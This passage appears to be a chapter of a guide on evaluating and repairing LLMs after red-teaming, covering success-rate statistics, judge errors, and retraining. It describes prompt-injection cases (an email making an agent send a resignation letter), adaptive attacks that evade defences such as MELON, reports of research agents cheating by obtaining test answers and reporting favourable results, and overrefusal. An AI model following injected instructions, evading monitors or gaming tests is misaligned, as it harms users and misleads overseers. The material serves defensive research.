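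Davis and colleagues proposed a judge in which one model tries to reconstruct the original request from the reply alone. Another query produces five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The judge then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and decides which of the two matches the original, if either does. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. A refusal should not count as a success, because it contains no answer from which to reconstruct the request.

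The table gives the average distance between each judge's score and the human label, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is complete disagreement. The figures for the last three judges are averages over three small language models.

| Type of reply | Search for refusal phrases | Model asked yes or no | StrongREJECT rubric | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General refusal | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
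| Refusal specific to the request | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Incoherent text | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Incomplete answer | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Substantive answer | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The phrase search had the worst error of the four, 0.56, on a separate set of replies to jailbreak attacks, although it looks surprisingly good here apart from accepting all the gibberish. Reconstruction rarely mistook a failure for a success, and it narrowed the range of results for I-GCG from 6–88% to 36–48%. But it missed many real successes, so a low success rate from this judge does not show that a model is safe. StrongREJECT did far worse here than in Mu's comparison, probably in part because the models applying its rubric were much smaller. The rankings may not hold for larger judges.

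### Replies that are hard to classify

Some disagreements come from the definition of success. If the shop's assistant makes up a staff code, the script finds no match and records a failure, which is correct if success means leaking the real code. A language model that doesn't know the real code might record a success, which is correct if the assistant's willingness to reveal it counts as success.

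The same problem arises when a chatbot agrees to a dangerous request but gives instructions that would not work. StrongREJECT's rubric penalises vague or unconvincing answers, but a false answer can be specific and convincing. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged compliance, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. This is a reasonable test of a model's refusals, but it overstates how much an attacker could do with the answers. Testers interested in both should record compliance and usefulness to an attacker separately, and will need an expert or a practical test to check whether the answers work.

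An attack can also already contain the forbidden content. Suppose a former employee emails the shop to ask whether an old discount code still works, and the assistant quotes the message in its reply. If the code is still current, the script finds it in the outgoing mail and reports a leak, although the assistant revealed nothing. Davis and colleagues tell their reconstructing model to ignore anything the reply merely restates. The shop can avoid most of these errors by changing the dummy code before each run and checking that it doesn't appear in the attack. A person should still read any exceptions, because a reply such as "yes, that code is valid" leaks information by confirming a guess.

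Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. If a shop tells its assistant not to "discuss staff discounts", a strict judge might flag the reply "Staff discounts are only for employees". The shop has to decide whether that reply breaks the rule, because a better judge would not resolve the ambiguity.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 published test prompts that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies and found that some did not clearly do so. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly sought an answer that would break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The study that introduced the prompts had reported success rates above 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the attacks counted as successes may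 have been permitted questions that the models were right to answer. Whoever is responsible for the policy should therefore decide how to classify some borderline examples before the test begins.

### Success per attempt and per goal

The attack success rate can have two different denominators. Suppose a tester has K goals and makes N attempts at each:

per-attempt rate = successful attempts / (K × N)  
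per-goal rate = goals with at least one successful attempt / K

If a shop tests an AI system with 100 attack emails for each of ten goals and ten emails work, the per-attempt success rate is 1%. The per-goal rate is 10% if all ten successes achieved the same goal, and 100% if each achieved a different one. A company choosing between two models might look at the per-attempt rate, but the per-goal rate matters more to a thief who needs only one working email.

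Dziemian (2026) reports per-attempt success rates from a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. The attackers broke all 13 models, but per-attempt rates can be low even when every system is vulnerable. An attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases.

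If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 attempts. But this calculation assumes that all goals are equally hard. Suppose half are impossible and half have a 2% chance per attempt. The average is still 1%, but the expected per-goal rate after 100 attempts is

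½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

After 1,000 attempts, the rate is almost 100% in the first case and still 50% in the second. Publishing only the average hides this difference.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse than ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, on a single attempt, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

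They also tried to predict the per-goal rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100. The obvious method is to estimate each goal's chance of success from its own 100 attempts and put it into the formula above. This gives a chance of zero to any goal with no successes. Yet a goal with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve describing how the chances vary across goals. For n attempts observed and N attempts predicted, their formula is

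predicted rate at N = 1 − (1 − observed rate at n) × (n / N)ᵃ

The exponent a comes from the fitted curve. If attacks have achieved 80% of goals after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the predicted success rate after 1,000 attempts is about 90%. On HarmBench, the predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The beta distribution assumes that every goal has some chance of success, however small. If the discount code is no longer in the prompt, no number of requests will extract it from there, and the formula would eventually predict too high a rate.

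These calculations also depend on the attempts being independent. An attacker that learns from each reply, as PAIR's does, can improve, so its first few attempts are poor predictors of the rest. If a program sends the same email 100 times to a target whose settings always produce the same answer, that amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many replies were distinct.

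A developer might instead want to know how reliably an attack works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. An attack with a 90% chance of success per attempt would pass that test only 35% of the time over ten attempts, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A tester can correct a success rate if people have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes. The observed rate combines the two:

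observed rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% reports a 10% success rate, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 59 succeeded, and the judge flagged 53 of them along with 47 of the 941 failures. Although it classified about 95% of the failures correctly, nearly half of the successes it reported were false positives.

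*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and recommends estimating the two error rates from a sample labelled by people. The sample has to be large enough. If people check 100 failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly flagged five as successful, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The corrected success rate in the example would be 9% if the false-positive rate were 2%, but below zero if it were 11%. A negative success rate is impossible, so in that case false alarms alone could explain the result.

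*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If a judge flags 55% of successes and 45% of failures, the correction divides by the difference, 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. Some of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were about that weak, so no formula could have reliably corrected their results.

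That paper uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In the example above, this would give 5.3%, because it removes the false alarms but does not add back the successes the judge missed. Best-of-N is an attack that makes many randomly altered attempts and keeps any success. In one comparison, the correction moved it from the highest success rate to the lowest.

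Judge errors distort best-of-N results most because false alarms accumulate across attempts, just as successes do. Suppose a goal is impossible, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of failures. If its errors are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts. A tester who applies the correction to the per-goal rate, using error rates measured on single replies, will get the wrong answer. It is safer to have a person confirm at least one success for each goal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first, which gives that person more than one to check.

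### No successes in 1,000 attempts

If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. The usual approach is to find the highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. The actual rate may be lower, but at 0.3% an attacker who sent 10,000 emails could expect about 30 successes.

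The bound holds only if the judge misses no successful attacks. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. The attempts must also be independent draws from the same source, so ten emails sent 100 times each would not qualify. If the shop divides its 1,000 emails among ten goals, the 0.3% applies to the average across those goals. For any one goal, with only 100 attempts, the bound is about 3%.

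The bound also doesn't cover attacks from another source. If all 1,000 emails ask openly for a discount, their failure is no evidence that an email posing as the technical team would fail, and that email was the one that worked in the shop's first test. NIST similarly says that security tests must keep changing because real attackers look for new methods and tailor them to their targets. Even if every attack in a fixed set fails, that doesn't show whether the defence would survive an attacker that adapts to it.

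### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if they measure comparable things and each rate accurately measures what it is meant to. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. One study reported that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got a single reply from its final prompt. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt produces at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing the two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with the three-year rate for another.

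They then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent each of the 160 prompts in the set that included the question about dating apps, unaltered, to another Llama 2 model 50 times, with a setting that made the replies highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% with about as many attempts, although a different judge scored it. Because some of the prompts were harmless, neither figure is a good measure of danger. But anyone who reports an attack's best result from 50 attempts should show that it succeeds more often than sending the plain request 50 times.

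Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers can break exactly half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge could report a 46% success rate for the first system if it caught 76% of successes and counted 16% of failures as successes. It could report 60% for the second if those figures were 90% and 30%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

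Comparing two models directly is reasonable if both face the same goals and kinds of attack, the attacker has the same number of attempts and the same information, and the tester uses the same rule to combine the attempts. The judge's errors must also be similar for both models, or the tester must correct for them. The sample must be large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Success rates from separate papers seldom meet all these conditions, and many papers omit the details a reader would need to check them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation.

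### What the NIST profile asks of a metric

Suggested action MS-2.5-001 in the NIST profile advises organisations not to extrapolate a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". A company would be ignoring this advice if it tried 20 jailbreaks from the internet on its chatbot and announced that the chatbot was secure, or if it took 1,000 failed attacks of a single kind as proof of general safety.

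In MS-2.13-001, NIST recommends that organisations create "measurement error models" for the metrics they use before release and show that each metric has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Organisations should also estimate and document any bias or statistical variation, including in exercises that rely on human feedback. For complicated social concepts such as hateful content, NIST recommends involving subject experts.

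Correcting for a judge's errors uses a simple measurement error model, so a red team that reports the correction, the judge's error rates and the sample sizes has met part of this request. The team must still show that the judge's definition of success matches the harm in question. The shop could state that its rate is the share of 1,000 emails that caused the assistant to send the dummy code to someone who did not already have it. It could add how many emails staff checked by hand, how many leaks the script missed and how many it reported wrongly. Under another action, MS-1.1-009, it would also list the risks it could not measure and explain why.

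NIST does not give a formula, a minimum number of human labels or an acceptable error rate. Its advice is still sound, and many of the published success rates that Chouldechova and colleagues examined would not meet it.

NIST has since published more detailed statistical guidance, though for benchmarks, not red teaming. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend models that estimate the difficulty of each test item and separate the sources of variation in the results. A red team could use the same approach to distinguish nearly impossible goals from those an attacker would achieve with a few hundred more attempts.

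## Using findings to change the model or the system

A success rate measures how often an attack works, but developers also need to know why it works before they can fix the fault. In the shop's first test, an email disguised as a message from the technical team got the assistant to paste its settings, including the staff discount code, into a reply. The shop now has to use the log of that attack to work out a fix.

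### From log entry to repair

The shop begins by reproducing the failure. It sets up the practice copy with the same model version, prompt and tools, puts in a new dummy code, and sends the email 20 times. Suppose the code leaks seven times, or 35% of the time. Even if the shop changed nothing, the next email would fail to extract the code 65% of the time, so one refusal after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If the repair had no effect, ten refusals in a row would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

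Next, the shop looks for similar cases in the log. One email asked the assistant to translate its settings, another asked it to proofread them, and a third came from a supposed new employee who needed a copy. The wording differs, but each email gives an innocent reason for wanting the instructions and never mentions a discount, so the shop treats them as examples of one fault. Although another email also claimed to come from the technical team, the shop files it separately because it changed a customer's delivery address, which the order software should have blocked.

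To find the cause, the shop changes one thing at a time. When it deletes the claim about the technical team, the code still leaks, so the impersonation was not essential. The shop then takes the code out of the prompt, and the assistant pastes in the returns policy instead. The fault therefore has two causes: the assistant shares its instructions with anyone who gives a plausible reason, and the shop put a secret in them.

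The shop can remove the second cause without changing the model by moving the discount check into its order software. An employee includes the code in an order, the assistant passes it on, and the software replies only that the discount does or does not apply. The assistant no longer holds a copy of the code that it could send to a stranger. With this design, an attacker could keep guessing codes until one worked, so the software should limit the number of guesses or tie the discount to staff accounts.

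The shop then resends the attack emails that used to work, gives the attacker model a description of the new design, and lets it search again. It also sends ordinary emails, including staff orders, to check that the assistant still does its job.

### What each repair can fix

The shop could move the code because it controls its own prompt and software. Other faults need a change to the model, which only its developer can make. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs each successful attack with the reply the model should have given, and trains the model to produce that reply. This suits faults that the model could avoid by recognising the attack, such as giving dangerous instructions because the request was framed as a story.

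Preference training compares two replies to the same attack and makes the model more likely to give the better one. In reinforcement training, the model writes its own replies and a judge rewards the good ones, so nobody has to write a perfect answer. This is useful when a good response involves many steps, such as ignoring an instruction in a web page and then finishing the user's task. The results of both methods depend on the criteria used to judge replies. For example, an assistant rewarded only for keeping a code secret can get the full reward by refusing to answer any email.

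A filter works outside the model. An input filter checks a message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before anyone receives it. In MG-3.2-005, NIST recommends content filters, which can follow fixed rules or use another machine learning model. The shop could easily add a rule that blocks any outgoing email containing the discount code. That rule would stop the leak the shop found, but not one in which the assistant spelled the code out in words.

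Narrower permissions limit what a successful attack can do. If the order software lets the assistant change an address only on the sender's own orders, an injected instruction to redirect someone else's parcel fails even when the model follows it. This fix doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack, so it is usually the best choice for unauthorised actions. It can't prevent an insulting reply, and it makes the assistant less convenient. For example, a customer who wants to redirect a gift ordered from a relative's account will have to contact a person.

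If none of these repairs is enough, the developer can delay or cancel the release. It can also release a more limited version, such as one in which the assistant only drafts replies and staff must approve them.

### Early automated retraining: MART

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta automated the process from attack to retraining. They trained one copy of LLaMA, an open model with 65 billion parameters, as the attacker and another as the target. People supplied about 2,400 attack prompts, some for training and the rest for testing.

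In each round, the attacker model wrote new prompts resembling earlier successes, and the target model answered them. Two reward models trained on human preferences scored every answer for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both measures became training examples for the target.

On the test prompts, the share of answers that the safety judge counted as violations fell from 31.4% before the first round to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and finally 4.8%, a reduction of 84.7%. The share that human raters counted as violations fell less, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or 53.7% by Ge and colleagues' calculation. The human figure is the better guide, because the safety judge had also selected the training data and the target may have learned to score well with that judge in ways that people didn't value.

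Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still worked, too few for another round. The target could still have had weaknesses, and the researchers suggested that further progress would need other kinds of attack or human red teamers.

### Google's defence of Gemini

Google's Gemini models can read a user's email and calendar, which exposes them to the same kind of attack as the shop's assistant. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested and retrained them. In a typical test, the user mentions a passport number and later asks for a summary of an email. The email contains an injection meant to make Gemini send the number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so a single injection has to work across many conversations.

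Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks. The first was a version of TAP, the branching search described earlier. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will follow the injection. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability. In every setting, at least one of the three attacks succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defences. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to develop.

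To train Gemini 2.5, the team built a set of examples in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations involving different tools, topics and private information.
2. They inserted injections that worked, and had a model expand these into many thousands more.
3. They added a warning about private data to the prompt, collected Gemini's replies, and kept those that ignored the injection and completed the user's task.

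They then trained the model to give these replies and also used reinforcement learning. They used the email tool in training and held back the calendar tool for testing. The table shows how often the best injection from each attack obtained a passport number.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
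| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points, but the falls varied widely. After training, the attack that used random tokens almost never succeeded, while TAP, which writes ordinary language, still nearly always succeeded in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues think that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have offset some of the training's benefit, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's better. The two models also differ in other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training.

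Shi and colleagues write that without new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. Their 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. These prompts were a held-out test in one respect, because they involved five tools that were absent from the training examples. But the attacker had not had a chance to look for weaknesses specific to Gemini 2.5.

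This is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns to handle its training examples and close variants without learning a rule that covers new ones. A developer can reduce the risk by holding back whole tools, goals and attack methods from training, not just a random sample of prompts. It should also run a fresh search against the finished model.

Adding a second defence helped much more. The team put a warning at the end of Gemini 2.5's prompt, after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate on the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this test the warning provided most of the protection and the training added a little. These figures are for the model alone, and Google's products have further safeguards.

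### Twelve defences that looked strong

The Gemini team also tested eight add-on defences, including filters and changes to the prompt, on the older model. For each of their three attacks, they ran the search both with and without the defence in place. In 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, the attack developed with the defence in place did at least as well as the one developed without it. It did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defended model gave the search less useful feedback. A careful tester should therefore try both kinds of search.

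Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this lesson to 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search methods not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They used gradients, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model proposed changes to the most promising attacks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much computing power that took, so they gave the attackers plenty of it.

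| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
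| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter out suspected attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

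The Data Sentinel figure is the target's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. This accuracy was about as high as an undefended model's. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

The fixed set of standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks succeeded because they targeted what each defence relied on. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task to the model, so the attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step in that task. The models trained to resist injections often failed when the attack imitated the format of system instructions.

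MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tools' results, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. This relies on an injection causing the same action whether or not the user's request is present. An attacker who knew this added a condition to the injection so that it did nothing when the agent was only summarising. The two runs then differed, and MELON raised no alarm.

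The attacks that passed the filters often looked like routine office messages, such as a note about a new record-keeping policy, so a filter could block them only by also blocking many genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues got their attacks past several filters in a row, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues checked the automated successes by hand to rule out mistakes by the judge.

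Some of these attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack, such as the filter search's access to each filter's confidence score. A defence that fails after thousands of attempts may still be worth having if the shop limits the number of emails from one sender and investigates repeated failures.

The failures of the trained defences also suggest how to improve training. In earlier research on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, but developing new attacks throughout training gave some. OpenAI later took the second approach with GPT-Red, training the attacker and the target together.

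### OpenAI's repair cycle for Atlas

A developer can also accept that no repair will be final and keep looking for new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the browser agent. Before choosing a final injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its actions and reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders.

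In one attack, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the message.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on newly discovered attacks, giving priority to those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The records of successful attacks also showed where better monitoring, clearer safety instructions or other safeguards could have helped. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can put that technique through the same cycle.

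The December 2025 announcement did not include success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much safer Atlas had become. OpenAI considered prompt injection, like online fraud, unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it didn't need, give it specific tasks, and read its requests for confirmation before it sent an email or bought something. The first two precautions limit what an attacker can exploit, and the last gives the user a chance to stop an unwanted email, such as a resignation letter, before it is sent.

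### Overrefusal

Almost any repair can cause overrefusal, which means refusing, or failing to complete, a legitimate request. A shop assistant that refused every email would never leak a discount code, but it would be useless. After training on attacks in which someone poses as technical staff, a shop assistant might refuse to tell a customer how to change the settings for parcel notices. An agent can also overrefuse without explicitly declining, for example by ignoring a harmless instruction in a document that the user asked it to follow.

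Even an accurate filter can block more customers than attackers. Suppose the shop receives 5,000 emails a week, ten of them attacks, and its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other emails. It will block nine attacks and about 50 legitimate emails, so roughly 85% of the emails it blocks will be legitimate. Shi and colleagues set one of their filters to block 1% of harmless text, which they considered a high rate, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

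The warning that worked so well for Gemini has a similar drawback. A user may want an agent to give a passport number to an airline, and a blanket instruction not to reveal private information could prevent that. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, which suggests that its training did no serious general harm, but such a broad score could easily fail to show that the model had begun refusing legitimate tasks such as filling in travel forms.

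MART's second judge was an early attempt to avoid the problem. One prompt was for a tweet accusing someone of taking hard drugs because they lived in San Francisco. The target model's reply was a refusal that described this as a harmful stereotype. It scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so Ge and colleagues did not use it as a training example. Another prompt was for questions that people who wanted to skip paying taxes might ask an accountant. The reply included a warning that this was illegal and a list of questions about legal ways to save. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and they kept it. Their final model's helpfulness score was still 3% to 4% lower than after the first round.

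A test for overrefusal should include legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. The shop could send a genuine staff order containing the discount code, a customer's question about notification settings, and a complaint that quotes a suspicious email. As with attacks, it should keep some of these requests out of training and compare the results before and after the repair. A developer that publishes a lower attack success rate should also publish how these results changed.

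### Repairs devised by AI agents

AI models can also help design repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to correct ten faults in small open models, including compliance with jailbreaks, susceptibility to prompt injection, deception and sycophancy.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read earlier results and published research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

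gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resisted 60% of injections before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed 75% of the gap to full resistance (0.3 / 0.4). The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if a method makes no progress on any one of them. The jailbreak benchmarks used meaningless suffixes, role play and rewording, so a method that only taught the model to reject meaningless suffixes would have scored zero.

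For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one additional benchmark from the agents. The highest-scoring method improved the result on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger and in almost all of the conversations run with Petri. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Similarly, a developer who repairs a model against a single set of attacks risks an improvement that does not carry over to other attacks.

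According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception, the agents averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not test their proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

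Anthropic also tried the approach on a much more powerful model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours devising repairs for it. Sonnet 5's best method used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts (2.4%). It had recently learned that Claude could obtain test answers from a remote service and report only its most favourable results. Chen and colleagues therefore used the operating system to keep the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, rather than relying on instructions alone.

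They also rejected any method that clearly worsened general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. Those checks might miss overrefusal, since a model can solve equations as well as before and still refuse to answer a harmless question about medicines. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities it did not measure. It did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The repaired models also faced less persistent attacks than those of Nasr and colleagues, because each Petri conversation had at most five turns.

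### What NIST asks organisations to do with results

The NIST profile recommends "additional analysis" of red-teaming results before an organisation uses them in decisions, policies or risk management. It does not define this analysis, but a sensible start would be to reproduce the finding, check the judge's verdict and look for the cause. MG-4.2-002 recommends a similar investigation after an incident, to find the root causes and prevent a repeat.

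Before seeing the results, the shop should set the release thresholds that GV-1.3-002 calls for. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose ones the assistant has already met. It might require that a new search of 1,000 emails produces no confirmed leak or unauthorised change to an order, and that the assistant handles at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly. The second condition prevents the shop from meeting the first by making the assistant refuse everything.

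MS-4.2-005 recommends verifying and documenting how the results of structured public feedback, which for NIST includes red teaming, affect design, monitoring and the decision to release or withdraw a system. A short note would be enough for the shop. It could record that the leaked code led to a change in the order software, who approved the change, and which test showed it worked. If the shop accepted a fault instead, the note should explain why.

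In MS-2.7-006, NIST suggests measuring the rate at which an organisation carries out recommendations from security checks and incidents, and how quickly the system can improve in response. If the shop has acted on eight of ten recommendations, the rate is 80%. That could still be a poor result if those eight concern the assistant's tone and the other two concern customers' addresses. Reporting the rate separately for serious findings, along with the number of days each stayed open, would be more informative.

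MG-1.3-002 recommends monitoring how well risk controls work after a repair, using red teaming among other methods. MS-2.7-008 recommends checking that fine-tuning has not weakened existing safety and security controls. Neither action specifies whether the retest should use old attacks or new ones. An organisation could follow both by replaying its original attacks, the kind of test that made Gemini 2.5 and many of the 12 defences look stronger than they were.

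NIST's guidance also covers repairs that fail. GV-1.3-007 calls for a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk, and MG-1.3-001 mentions releasing a model in stages. Suppose the shop's final search finds no leaked codes, but the assistant misses the threshold because two of the 1,000 emails still change another customer's address. The shop could postpone the launch until the order software checks who owns each order, or launch on time with address changes switched off and send those requests to staff.

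## Training attacker and target against each other

Ge and colleagues stopped MART after four rounds because only about a tenth of the attacker model's new prompts still worked. Any attacker that improves more slowly than its target will reach that point, after which its prompts add little to the target's training.

The difficulty comes from how reinforcement training works. Suppose a developer has the shop's assistant write ten replies to each attack email, then makes the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely. An email that extracts the discount code 40% of the time will almost always produce some replies that leak it and some that don't. If an email works only 1% of the time, about 90% of the batches contain no leak. All ten replies in those batches get the same mark for security, so the model learns nothing about resisting attacks from comparing them. The assistant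 could still be easy to break with a different kind of email.

Self-play trains the attacker and the target together, so that each learns from the other's current behaviour. It is best known from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In red teaming, one model attacks and the other defends. Once the shop's assistant learns to distrust emails from the "technical team", they stop earning the attacker model any reward, and it learns to try something else, such as asking for a translation. The assistant then learns from its failures against the new attack.

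OpenAI compared self-play, in which the attacker and target both learn, with two simpler arrangements on direct prompt injection tasks: a frozen attacker, and a frozen attacker that could query the target and revise its attacks. The target in each case was a small GPT-5 series model. The target trained through self-play became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. During self-play, the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a new method and fell when the target learned to resist it. Simple attempts to override the system prompt appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks appeared late.

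In self-play, the players can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, each losing the ability to beat opponents it met earlier. To check for this, OpenAI matched saved versions of the attacker with saved versions of the target from different points in training. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the target, so the attacker was accumulating skill. An attacker trained against a fixed target learned mainly to beat that target and was more prone to mode collapse.

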